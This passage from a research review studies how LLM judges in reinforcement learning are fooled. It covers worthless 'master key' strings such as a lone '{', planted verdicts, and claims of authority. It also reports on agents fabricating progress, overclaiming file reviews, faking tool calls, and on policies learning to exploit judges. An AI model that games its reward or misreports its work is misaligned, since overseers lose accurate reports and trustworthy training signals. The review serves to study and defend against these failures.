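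That is good evidence that the question matters, at least in mathematics, but weaker evidence that the judge *solves* it. The prompt allowed only a one-word verdict, so an ordinary language model could not write out any working. Under that prompt, Qwen2.5-72B accepted "Solution" on 90.9% of AIME problems, far more than it could plausibly solve without working, though it may have memorised some of the answers. LLaMA3-8B, which can solve few AIME problems by any method, accepted 82% of the master keys there. Claude 4's average rate of accepting them rises from 4.7% on GSM8K to 28.2% on AIME, whereas it should fall on harder problems if the judge accepts whatever it can solve.

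A looser version of the idea fits these figures better. The judge may only detect that the reference looks like a sensible answer to the question, which takes much less skill than working out the answer. Removing the question would prevent this mistake too.

Separate evidence suggests that judges rely on their own knowledge when they should rely on the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and told judges to grade by the given reference. Each judge saw one response that matched the original reference and one that matched the replacement. In the harshest version, the replacement was a random answer of the same type from elsewhere in the dataset.

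On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. Half of the responses should have been accepted, so it would have scored about the same by rejecting everything. Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy fell to 35.1%, which is possible only if it accepted at least about 30% of the responses that contradicted the reference. In a similar test on general-knowledge questions, accuracy barely fell when the replacement reference was consistent with the judge's own answer.

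Reasoning had mixed effects here as well. Prompting GPT-4o to think step by step increased its drop on SciQ from 48.7 to 66.2 points. But a version of Qwen3-30B trained to reason lost only 13.8 points, compared with 49.3 for the version without that training, and GPT-5 lost 2.3.

So judges do override the reference, though newer ones seem to do it less. The results from Lee and colleagues make it more plausible that a judge relies on its own beliefs, but they don't show that this is why it accepts a colon. Most of the mistakes in their study were rejections of real answers when the reference was false, whereas a master key contains no answer and is judged against a correct reference.

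Solving the problem, or glancing at it, can account for only some of the false positives. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) provides the clearest counterexample. It left the question out of the prompt for several judges and still found very high false-positive rates. Qwen2.5-7B accepted a lone "{" as a correct answer on 69% of 471 mathematical problems, and the newer Qwen3.6-35B accepted it on 84.7%. These judges had no problem to solve and no question to check the reference against, so something else must explain why they accepted the brace, though Lyu and colleagues don't say what.

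### Markup, planted verdicts and claims of authority

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested a wider set of worthless answers, including some that, unlike master keys, were written to persuade the judge. They wrote examples of thirteen kinds and paired them with 471 problems from DeepScaleR, a collection of math training problems. A policy had already used two of these kinds, lone symbols and gibberish, to exploit one of their judges.

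Some of these tricks put the desired verdict in the answer itself, either stated outright, as if the grading had already happened, or wrapped in web-page markup or mathematical typesetting. Others imitate a message from the system that runs the judge, or give the judge an order. In a *claim of authority*, the writer claims special expertise and asserts that the answer is correct. A related trick is to announce that a proof exists without giving it.

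The table shows how often, in percent, each of four judges accepted six of these kinds. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a version of Qwen2.5 specialised for mathematics, and xVerify-3B is a small model that other researchers fine-tuned to check answers.

| Content of the answer | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B | xVerify-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone symbols | 29.7 | 8.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Gibberish | 9.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
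| Verdict in markup | 18.7 | 11.5 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Planted verdict | 35.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Claim of authority | 30.2 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Claim that a proof exists | 61.6 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 1.1 |

Specialising a model in mathematics seems to make it easier to fool as a judge. Even at 72 billion parameters, the mathematical version of Qwen2.5 accepted 12.0% of worthless answers across all thirteen kinds, while the general version accepted 1.2%.

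Huang and colleagues conclude that every judge that writes free text before its verdict is highly vulnerable, but their figures for Qwen2.5-72B don't support a claim that broad. Those figures also look incompatible with the earlier ones from Zhao and colleagues, who found that the same model accepted blanks and punctuation marks between 18% and 91% of the time, depending on the mark and the benchmark.

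The prompts probably explain the difference. Huang and colleagues included the question only in prompts for judges fine-tuned to verify answers, so Qwen2.5-72B's prompt apparently left it out. They also told the judge to reject nonsense. Zhao and colleagues also got rates close to zero for Qwen2.5-72B in mathematics when they removed the question.

The average false-positive rate for a kind of string understates the danger, because a policy in training can repeat whichever string works best. For each problem, Huang and colleagues drew one example of each kind at random, so their 8.3% for Qwen2.5-7B on lone symbols is an average over strings that work and strings that don't. Lyu and colleagues used nearly the same prompt and measured 69% for the single string "{". They found that a string's false-positive rate can differ from the average for its kind by as much as 67 percentage points.

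Fine-tuning a judge to be more accurate can make it easier to fool. Huang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to verify answers. On responses that simple matching rules had failed to accept, the share of correct answers it recognised rose from 49% to 62%, and the share of its acceptances that were right rose from 68% to 73%. But its acceptance of claims of authority also rose, from 21.7% to 35.0%, and its acceptance of planted verdicts rose from 5.3% to 16.1%, while its acceptance of gibberish fell from 20.8% to 10.6%. The fine-tuned model's prompt included the question and the original model's apparently didn't, so some of the increase may come from the question rather than the training.

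xVerify did far better, and Huang and colleagues offer two explanations. It outputs "correct" or "incorrect" directly, so an answer can't steer its reasoning on the way to a verdict. Its training also concentrated on separating right answers from wrong ones, which may have taught it to ignore everything else. The second explanation is more convincing. The general-purpose judges that Zhao and colleagues tested also replied with a single word, and many of them accepted most of the master keys.

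### Length and presentation

Preferring long or tidy answers is a milder fault in a judge than accepting an empty answer, but it is harder to measure because length often goes with quality. A longer report can cover more of what the reader asked for. The preference becomes an error when the extra text adds nothing.

Much of the early evidence comes from pairwise judging, in which a judge chooses between two responses. Several popular benchmarks use this method to rank chat models by how often the judge prefers their responses to a fixed competitor's. As Zhao and colleagues recount, Zheng and colleagues showed in 2024 that models that output nonsensical strings could score highly on several of these benchmarks. These *null models* gave the same reply to every prompt, so a leaderboard position could come entirely from the judge's weaknesses.

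Lee and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, report that LLM judges prefer longer outputs, well-formatted ones, answers that express no uncertainty and their own writing. Al Masoud and colleagues note that the order of the responses also influences the choice. A 2025 study by Wang and colleagues, summarised by Zhao and colleagues, found that judges trained to reason were also noticeably more likely to prefer the second of two responses when a phrase like "wait, let me think about it" was placed between them.

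The effect of such a preference depends on what the judge returns. In a pairwise comparison or a yes/no verdict, a slight preference for headings changes the outcome only in close cases. With a finely graded score, it can separate responses that are otherwise equal. Because GRPO removes the scale of the rewards, even a tiny bonus for bullet points produces the largest possible advantage if only one of a group of otherwise equal reports has them. Ordinary variation in the other scores would shrink that advantage, but a consistent preference still pushes the policy in the same direction on every prompt.

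Formatting can also matter when the judge has a reference answer to compare against. Qwen2.5-14B rejected nearly all the worthless answers of five of the six kinds in the table above, but accepted 16.4% of those that wrapped a verdict in markup. Those answers combined formatting with a false claim, so the result doesn't show that markup alone would have worked.

### How newer judges do

Most of the judges discussed so far date from 2024 or early 2025, but Lyu and colleagues audited a set that includes two models from 2026. They took the thirteen kinds of worthless answer from Huang and colleagues, added openers like "Thought process:" as a fourteenth, and used one fixed string for each kind. Every judge graded all fourteen strings on the same 471 problems. Lyu and colleagues also measured most judges' ordinary accuracy on 1,000 answers from a small model, half right and half wrong.

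| Judge | Accuracy on ordinary answers | Accepts "{" | Accepts "Thought process:" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 93.3% | 13% | 37% |
| The same model, fine-tuned to verify answers | 97.9% | 63% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.7% | 69% | 86% |
| xVerify-0.5B | 98.5% | at most 0.4% | at most 0.4% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | not measured | 84.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | not measured | 0% | 1.5% |

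Choosing a judge by accuracy alone would favor Qwen2.5-7B, which is among the easiest to fool. xVerify is nearly as accurate and is almost never fooled.

Qwen3.6-35B has one very large weakness, the brace. Its highest acceptance rate on any other string was 3.2%, for "Thought process:". An audit that left out the brace would have rated it as one of the safest judges available. Qwen3.8-27B, tested with the same prompt and settings, ever accepted only two of the fourteen strings, and it accepted "True" on only 0.4% of problems.

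Newer judges may still be vulnerable. Both models come from one developer, and the strings had been public since 2025, so Qwen3.8's training data could have included them or similar ones. The audit also covers only short mathematical answers graded against a reference, which are much easier to grade than an agent's report. For the strings it tested, zero acceptances in 471 trials rule out only rates above about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. Lyu and colleagues didn't train a policy against Qwen3.8, because the strings they knew about worked too rarely, so we don't know whether a policy would find one they hadn't tried.

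## Can an agent's own account of its work fool the judge?

A judge grading a trajectory reads both evidence from the environment, such as loaded pages and tool results, and the agent's own commentary. The agent explains each step as it goes and usually closes with a report on what it achieved. An agent that failed can therefore tell the judge that it succeeded without altering the record of its actions.

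Judges can accept an agent's false account of its work even when nobody is deliberately trying to fool them. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) compared the verdicts of twelve judges with expert labels of success or failure on 1,302 trajectories from four web agents. For every judge, at least 30% of the trajectories it accepted were failures. In one case, an agent tried several times to filter a list by a unique ID and failed, then wrote that the filter was in place. The judge repeated the claim and passed the trajectory. In another, the user wanted the product in the second row and second column, but the agent opened one from the first row. The agent seems to have made an honest mistake in reading the page, and the judge accepted its description.

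Examples like these don't show how much the commentary matters, because an agent that describes its work well may also take actions that look more like success. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), which also uses *AgentRewardBench* trajectories, one GPT-4o judge accepted between 4.7% and 17.9% of failed trajectories, depending on which agent produced them. Those agents differed in their actions as well as their commentary.

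### The same actions with different thoughts

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) starts with a case study of two web agents, both running on gpt-5-mini, that attempted 50 tasks such as booking and shopping. The researchers told one agent to report problems plainly and the other to sound like an expert and present any problem as minor. Both completed nearly the same share of tasks, but the judges overstated the expert-sounding agent's success rate, GLM-4.1V by 19.6 percentage points and GPT-4o by 22.9.

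Some of that excess is ordinary leniency. In the study's larger dataset, GPT-4o accepts 29% of failed trajectories and rejects 8% of successful ones before any rewriting. Assuming half the tasks fail, these errors alone would add about 10 points. The judges did rate the confident agent well above the plain one, so style mattered, but less than the headline gaps suggest. An instruction about tone could also change what an agent does, so the researchers ran a controlled experiment.

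In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote the agent's thoughts at every step of 800 trajectories, 300 of them from *AgentRewardBench*, while the actions and screenshots stayed the same. Nine models that can read images served as judges. Rewriting the thoughts can't turn a failed booking into a successful one, so a robust judge should give the same verdict as before.

The main measure is the *judgment flip rate*, the probability that a judge accepts a rewritten trajectory given that it correctly rejected the original:

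judgment flip rate = P(judge accepts the rewritten version | judge rejected the original)

An inconsistent judge would flip some verdicts even if it read the same text twice, so the change in the false-positive rate is also useful, because it counts verdicts that move in either direction. When Claude invented progress in the agent's thoughts, GPT-4o accepted 41.8% of the failures it had originally rejected. Those rejections made up 70.8% of all failures, so these flips alone would raise the false-positive rate by 29.6 points. The actual rise was 27.3 points, so about 2% of all failures went from accepted to rejected, compared with 29.6% that went from rejected to accepted.

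Claude rewrote the thoughts in five ways. Two changed only the style:

- *Competence boosting* made the agent sound decisive and in control.
- *Reflective reasoning* made it sound slow and careful.

The other three changed the content:

- *Progress fabrication* invented completed steps.
- *Environment blaming* invented obstacles, such as a slow page, to excuse odd behaviour.
- *Task reinterpretation* redefined the goal so that the agent's actions seemed to meet it.

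Competence boosting is the closest of these to plain self-praise. The instructions to Claude forbade new claims about what had happened, so the agent sounded more capable without saying anything false about the task. This raised false-positive rates by 5 to 10 points. Fabricated progress raised them by 20 to 30 points for GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V. Reflective reasoning had relatively little effect.

We should keep self-praise and fabrication apart because they call for different behaviour from a judge. A judge can check an invented step against the record and find that it never happened. Nothing in the record can confirm or refute a confident tone, so the judge has to ignore it. (A policy can also learn self-praise in training, which the next section covers.)

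The judges varied widely. The table shows the four judges for which the paper reports the effect of fabricated progress both with and without a warning in the judge's prompt. The first two numeric columns describe the original trajectories. *Recall* is the share of truly successful trajectories that the judge accepts.

| Judge | Recall | False-positive rate | Rise from fabricated progress | Rise with a warning |
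|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 80.2% | 6.4% | 7.5 points | 3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.1% | 15.6% | 7.5 points | 3 points |
| GPT-4o | 91.6% | 29.2% | 27 points | 18 points |
| Pixtral-12B | 90.7% | 41.9% | 36 points | 32 points |

Ordinary accuracy is again a poor guide to robustness. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 have almost the same F1 scores (0.850 and 0.855), which combine recall with the share of acceptances that are right. Yet fabricated progress raised GPT-4o's false-positive rate by more than three times as many percentage points as Claude Sonnet 4's.

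Fabricated progress still raised GPT-4o's false-positive rate by 17.5 points when a written caption replaced each screenshot, so difficulty reading images explains only part of the effect.

The labels are a weakness of the study. Experts had labelled the 300 borrowed trajectories, but GPT-5 labelled the other 500. The researchers checked GPT-5's labels against one person's on 50 tasks and found perfect agreement. However, the precision and recall they report for two other models on the same tasks imply that the sample contained at most four successes, so the agreement is weak evidence that GPT-5 can recognise a success. Wrong labels would shift the false-positive rates, but they couldn't explain why a judge changes its verdict when only the agent's thoughts change.

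### How a judge accepts the wrong date

In one such trajectory, the user wanted a hot-spring package in Beppu, Japan, from March 30 to April 2, 2025, with breakfast and dinner.

At step 3, the agent clicked March 31 as the check-in date. Its original thought, that it needed to select March 30, didn't match the click but described only an intention. In the rewritten version, the agent claimed that it had selected March 30 and that the system had confirmed the date.

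At step 7, the agent clicked on April 1. In its original thought, it mentioned needing to correct the check-out date, but in the rewritten version it claimed that both dates were set for a three-night stay. The agent then filtered for breakfast and dinner, opened a hotel and chose a room at ¥15,325 a night. In its rewritten closing message, it claimed to have found the exact package requested, with the correct dates.

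Gemini-2.5-Flash rejected the original because of the check-in date. It accepted the rewritten version and praised the agent for applying the required filters. The list of actions in its prompt still included a click on March 31, so the judge could have caught the mistake without studying a screenshot.

A judge can also go wrong when the rewriting invents no clicks or pages. In another task, the agent had to find cruises through the Suez Canal and list how long they lasted. It wandered through one company's pages about Croatia and the Great Lakes, then gave up. Task reinterpretation presented this as a systematic search that had established that the company offered no such cruise. Gemini had originally criticised the agent for missing obvious places to look, but it now accepted the absence of cruises as a valid finding. Checking each claimed action against the record wouldn't have prevented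 this, because the agent had visited those pages. The judge needed to check whether those visits justified the conclusion.

### Warnings, rubrics and more computation

The simplest remedy is a warning, and the researchers instructed the judges to base their verdicts on actions and screenshots and not to trust the agent's thoughts blindly. This more than halved the effect of fabricated progress on the two most robust judges but hardly helped Pixtral (see the table), and the relative improvement was smallest for the most vulnerable judges.

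WebJudge, an existing method in which the judge first lists the key points that the task requires and then checks them, helped some judges but was less consistent than the warning. Even with a rubric, a judge can still rely on the agent's own account as evidence that the requirements were met.

Giving the judge more computation helped somewhat. Fabricated progress raised GPT-4o's false-positive rate by 93% with four votes per trajectory and by about 84% with up to 32. These percentages appear to be relative to the judge's original rate, though the paper is unclear on this, which would make the improvement from extra votes only two or three percentage points. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 think for 8,000 tokens instead of 1,000 reduced the increase from roughly 36% to 22%. Under competence boosting, the benefit of longer thinking faded at larger budgets.

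Hiding the thoughts removes this channel, but it lowered o4-mini's recall by about 13 points and also lowered recall for most other judges. A record of clicks on numbered page elements can be hard to follow without an explanation of what the agent was trying to do. Hiding the thoughts or giving a strong warning reduced the flip rate by up to 30–40% in relative terms, but also reduced recall by 10 to 20 points. Hiding the thoughts also doesn't address false claims in the final answer, which the judge usually has to read.

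The researchers conclude that such measures mainly make judges stricter, not better at telling real progress from fake. I think this is right about prompts, but choosing a better judge can improve both. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 both accepted 84.1% of the original successes, but GPT-5-mini accepted 7.8% of the failures and Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 15.6%.

A more basic limit is that an outside model, Claude, wrote the misleading thoughts on the experimenters' instructions, so the study measures how judges respond to such text, not how often an agent would produce it. Its results could understate the danger, since Claude wrote only one version of each trajectory and never tried to improve it against a judge. They could also overstate it, because a real agent reads its earlier thoughts when it chooses its next action. An agent that falsely writes that the date is set may never go back to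 fix it, and so might fail some tasks it would otherwise have completed.

### Do agents overstate their work without being told to?

Agents' accounts of their own work often fool the judge. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest recent measurement in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They gave twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, five jobs that involved reviewing a collection of files. The files fitted in each model's context window. The prompt applied no pressure to cheat, but it did ask the agent to report how it had scoped its review.

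A program checked which files each agent had opened, counting a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line that appeared nowhere else. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent missed at least one file. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs it explicitly claimed to have reviewed everything, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. The combined share of incomplete runs with either problem was lowest for Opus 5, at 59%, and highest for GPT-5.6 Luna, at 96%.

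Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that had touched every file. A judge that read only the final report could not have distinguished the two kinds of agent. Smyth and colleagues used an LLM judge to classify the reports, but they also gave it the program's list of opened files.

Five demanding scenarios can't show how common the behaviour is in general, especially since the team chose them partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce it. But false reports are also common outside the laboratory. For *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents. They compared each report with the agent's earlier actions and found at least one false or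 unsupported claim in 37%.

In a separate set of 339 claims that the agent retracted after users challenged them, 69% overstated success. Many of these agents had done real work. One added code to create missing database tables and said the tables would now exist, but the code discarded every instruction it was supposed to run, so it couldn't create them. A judge that checked only whether the edit had been made would have accepted the report.

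*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a similar pattern from experience. It reports that AIs often oversell their work and claim to have finished when they haven't, mostly on larger and harder tasks. This is an impression rather than a measurement, but these are the kinds of tasks for which developers are most likely to need a judge.

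It is less clear why agents do this. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) suggests that training favours answers that look helpful and complete, and that agents often get little indication that a tool has failed. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) supports the second explanation. After a failed tool call, agents asserted a value they didn't have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10–25% of cases. When the prompt included one extra sentence naming a failure state, this dishonesty fell by an order of magnitude. So some fabrication comes from agents that don't realise anything went wrong, or have no obvious way to report it. This can't explain the file reviews, where the agent's own record showed which files it had opened. Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewarded the appearance of completion, but they didn't test this.

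### Do judges and users believe these claims?

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested judges on false claims that agents had made unprompted. Most of the data came from tau2-bench, which simulates customer service and checks the final state of a database. Agents claimed success in 45–48% of failed airline and retail tasks, but in only 3% of failed telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Telecom was the only domain where the customer could do this, so we can't be sure that the checking caused the difference.

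Advani then tested whether five judges could distinguish false successes from real ones. The measure was AUROC, which here is the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher failure score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the best result across all judges and prompts was 0.64. Supplying the full task specification didn't improve on that.

Comparisons between two failed attempts may matter more for reinforcement learning. When one agent falsely claimed success and the other admitted failure, judges usually scored the honest agent lower. The AUROC ranged from 0.18 to 0.30, so this happened in roughly 70–82% of pairs. If every attempt in a GRPO group fails, such a judge gives the highest reward to an agent that hides its failure, and training makes that behaviour more common.

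Advani attributes the errors to confident closing language, and a preliminary test supports this. Rewriting honest admissions of failure in a confident style flipped the verdict in about 20–25% of cases. But the wording can't be the whole explanation, because removing the closing message raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's AUROC only from 0.58 to 0.64, and removing everything the agent had written raised it only to 0.61. These judges were also bad at working out from the tool records whether the task was complete, which probably made them rely more on what the agent said.

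There is less evidence about users. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 22.6% of these, the agent had reported its own work inaccurately, and that share grew over time even as the overall rate of objections fell. The study includes only problems that developers noticed and complained about, so it can't measure how many false reports they believed. In the challenged cases that Yang and colleagues traced, correcting a false report took an average of 4.3 further user messages and almost 13 minutes of agent time.

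Unlike a busy developer, a grader can read the entire record every time, but that helps only if the record is genuine. The web agents in *Gaming the Judge* couldn't alter their screenshots, but agents with more control over their environment may be able to. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working in isolation attacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to game an evaluation. Some expected the scorer to inspect their trajectories and experimented with tampering. Smyth and colleagues cite a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

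## Which weaknesses does a policy find during training?

Zhao and colleagues first noticed master keys in a training run where the policy came to use them almost exclusively. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions with REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm, while Qwen2.5-72B judged each answer against a reference. During the run, responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence from the base policy surged. On 5,000 new questions, the trained policy wrote only "Thought Process:" 94.26% of the time, and nearly all its other responses were similar openers. The judge accepted about 90% of them.

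The run had a KL penalty of 0.01 per nat, which was much too weak to prevent this. As a worked example, suppose the base policy writes only "Thought Process:" once in a million responses. A policy that always does so has a KL divergence of ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats, and pays a penalty of about 0.14. With 90% of its answers accepted, it still earns 0.76 after the penalty, so an honest policy would have to answer more than three-quarters of the questions correctly to beat it. (This ignores the reward normalisation in the actual run.)

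The whole run produced only 120,000 responses, so a policy would probably never try an answer that had a one-in-a-million chance. The base policy probably wrote bare openers such as "Thought Process:" more often than that, or the policy reached them gradually by shortening longer answers that began the same way. The judge accepts several other master keys about as readily, so its false-positive rates can't explain why the policy settled on this one.

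### Exposure

Training can reinforce an exploit only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues combine the two conditions in a quantity they call *exposure*:

exposure = propensity × false-positive rate

*Propensity* is how often the policy produces a given pattern when sampled. Lyu and colleagues multiply the product by 256, the number of responses in each training step, so their figures are the expected number of rewarded exploits per step.

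In one run by Lyu and colleagues, the policy wrote a lone "{" in 2.46% of its responses before training, and the judge accepted it 69% of the time, which gave the brace an exposure of about 4.3. The judge accepted "Thought process:" more often, 86% of the time, but the policy wrote it in only 0.66% of responses, so its exposure was about 1.5. The policy exploited the brace first, as the researchers had predicted.

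Exposure could also explain why the policy in Huang and colleagues' experiments exploited a judge they had fine-tuned for accuracy but didn't exploit the original model, even though the original also accepted many worthless answers. Testing the judge alone can't show why, because it doesn't measure what the policy tends to write.

### Planting the exploits at three doses

Lyu and colleagues couldn't test their idea on an ordinary policy because theirs almost never produced an exploit. Of the 174,760 responses they sampled from Qwen2.5-1.5B on math problems, only 19 fell into any of the fourteen kinds of worthless answer in their audit. Even if a judge had accepted all 19, the combined exposure would have been below 0.03 per step.

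The researchers therefore planted the exploits by fine-tuning. They made three starting policies, each trained on 2,000 of the base policy's own correct answers, with some replaced by worthless strings. Each string made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples (6, 24 or 80 copies). The researchers rotated these frequencies across the three policies, so every string appeared once at each frequency. This broke any link between how common a string was and how readily judges accepted it.

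The team then measured each starting policy's propensities from 4,000 samples per difficulty level and recorded its own predictions before training with GRPO. Each run lasted 300 steps, with eight responses to each of 32 problems per step. The judge supplied the only reward, and there was no KL penalty. A separate program checked the answers but did not affect training.

Of the 36 main runs, 24 had four judges each grade the three policies on hard and on easy problems. Another nine had three further judges grade the same policies on hard problems only, and the last three used a policy with no planted strings. Lyu and colleagues counted a pattern as exploited when the share of outputs that followed it and passed the judge despite being wrong rose by at least five percentage points and stayed there at the next evaluation.

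In all 12 runs where exploitation occurred, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. That pattern also had the highest false-positive rate in 6 of these runs and the highest propensity in 2. In 5 runs, it had neither.

A static audit is still useful for predicting which patterns a policy will exploit. Across the 24 runs with the first four judges, exposure separated exploited from unexploited patterns with an AUROC of 0.974, compared with 0.937 for the false-positive rate alone. Many patterns were easy to rule out because the judge almost always rejected them. xVerify accepted almost no worthless responses, and none of the policies trained against it learned to exploit it. The false-positive rate is less useful for choosing among the patterns a judge accepts.

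The two judges in Huang and colleagues' puzzle behaved as exposure predicts. On hard problems, all three policies exploited the fine-tuned judge, but only one exploited the original. Each pair of runs started from the same policy, so the difference came from the judges.

Exposure also predicted when exploitation would begin. Doubling exposure roughly halved the number of steps before exploitation began, as we would expect if a policy needs a fairly fixed number of rewarded exploits before it learns a pattern. In the 12 runs, the first pattern exploited had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times before it passed the threshold.

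The fitted relationship predicts that the original policy would have taken about 11,000 steps, or nearly three million responses, if all 19 of its worthless responses had followed one pattern that the judge always accepted. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the data, but it suggests that a 300-step run can't show that a rare exploit is harmless in a much longer one.

### A smaller dose

In the main runs, worthless strings made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more contamination than any developer would overlook. Lyu and colleagues therefore ran a second test with only two strings at a time, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that one string had the higher propensity and the other had the higher false-positive rate.

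The table shows one of the two runs for each pair. The first and third pairs used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B as the judge, and the second used Qwen2.5-7B.

| Planted patterns | Propensity | False-positive rate | Exposure per step | Exploited first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of authority | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | Yes |
| Claim that a proof exists | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | No |
| "{" | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | Yes |
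| "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | No |
| Claim that a proof exists | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | Yes |
| Fake system notice | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | No |

In all six runs, the policy first exploited the pattern with the higher exposure, within the team's predicted range of steps. This took about two-thirds of the expected time because these patterns spread faster than they had in the main runs.

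### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

All 12 cases of exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the base policy had solved in one or two of eight attempts. None occurred on the easy problems, which it had solved in five to seven, even though some patterns there had exposures as high as 9.4.

The difference arises because GRPO normalises advantages within each group, so a rewarded response gets a larger advantage when fewer responses in its group are rewarded. Early in training, the exploitable judges accepted about a fifth of responses to hard problems and about two-thirds of responses to easy ones. An accepted response therefore had an advantage of about 1.9 on hard problems and 0.7 on easy ones, so each accepted exploit moved the policy much further on hard problems.

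How often the judge rejects an exploit also matters. Over many samples, training reinforces a pattern only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other responses. A string that passes 61% of the time beats the average when honest attempts pass 20% of the time, but falls slightly below it when they pass 65% of the time. Lyu and colleagues tried a score that accounts for this. It identified the same first exploits as exposure and better predicted that patterns on easy problems would not spread (an AUROC of 0.993 against 0.974).

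The hard and easy problems also came from different sources, and the team didn't compare the two within a single source. Still, the calculation gives a good reason to expect the effect elsewhere, and to worry about it most on problems where honest work seldom earns a reward. Those are often the problems developers want the policy to learn.

### What happens after the first exploit

A policy may later switch to another exploit. In three of the six runs with two planted strings, the second string became established 10, 20 or 130 steps after the first and had replaced it by step 300. The second string's exposure before training was as low as 0.89, less than half the lowest exposure of any pattern exploited in the main runs.

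When one exploit replaced another, the later one always had the higher false-positive rate. At first, an exploit competes mostly with honest attempts, and the policy reinforces whichever pattern earns rewards fastest. Once most responses in a group use the brace, the group's average acceptance approaches 69%, and "Thought process:" can become more common because the judge accepts it 86% of the time. This can happen only if the policy still produces that string. In one run, the policy had stopped writing the string with the higher false-positive rate by the time it would have had an advantage, so the first exploit remained.

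Lyu and colleagues also repeated four of the main runs with a rule that blocked one pattern. In two runs, they blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate. The policy exploited the same pattern as before, because it had never relied on the blocked one. In the other two, they blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first in the original run. The policy found another pattern to exploit, only 10 steps later than in the original in one run and 20 steps later in the other.

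The weakness with the highest exposure was the first one exploited in three of these four runs, while the one with the highest false-positive rate was not the first in any of them. In the remaining run, the fake system notice had the highest exposure. The judge accepted it 30% of the time, but also accepted 26% of the policy's ordinary outputs, so writing it brought almost no advantage. The policy first exploited a claim of authority instead.

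The evidence for exposure is strong in the setting that Lyu and colleagues tested, but that setting is narrow. They trained one 1.5-billion-parameter policy on mathematical problems with whole-number answers, and the 12 main runs with exploitation began from only three fine-tuned policies. They could detect only the fourteen kinds of worthless answer they already knew. The most important limitation is that they had to plant the exploits, so the experiment shows which exploit comes to dominate when a policy already produces several, but not how often an ordinary policy starts producing them. A policy can start doing so without planting, as one did in the collapsed run of Zhao and colleagues.

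### A bonus for self-praise

Most rubric-based training uses longer answers and finer scores than these experiments, which makes exploitation harder to identify. If a judge's score rises, the answers may have improved, or the policy may have found something the judge favours for no good reason. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made the two distinguishable by adding a known bias to the reward. Their environment, called CHERRL, uses two judges. One grades the response against a rubric, and the other adds a bonus if it detects a particular feature:

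proxy reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

The rubric score runs from 0 to 1, so the bonus is worth as much as half the maximum score. Wang and colleagues tested four features, one per run: particular words, a rigid format, a warm or polite tone, and self-praise. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions. Qwen3.5-27B served as both judges.

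The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. Wang and colleagues dated the start of exploitation by a gap between the proxy reward and the rubric score and a rise in the share of top-scoring responses that had the rewarded feature. They tried twelve combinations of thresholds and used the training step that came up most often.

| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Start of exploitation | Odds ratio |
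|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | Step 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | Step 91 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | Step 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | Step 301 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | Step 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | Step 478 | 0.53 |

The *odds ratio* measures whether the feature tended to accompany good answers during the first 60 steps, before exploitation began. It is the odds of finding the feature in a successful response (one with a rubric score above 0.5) divided by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one. For example, if one in ten unsuccessful responses contained self-praise, an odds ratio of 0.53 would mean that about one in eighteen successful responses did.

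Wang and colleagues argue that a policy discovers a bias sooner when the favored feature often appears in good work, because training for quality then reinforces the feature too. Self-praise was more common in poor answers, so training for quality discouraged it, and the policy took much longer to exploit the bonus for self-praise.

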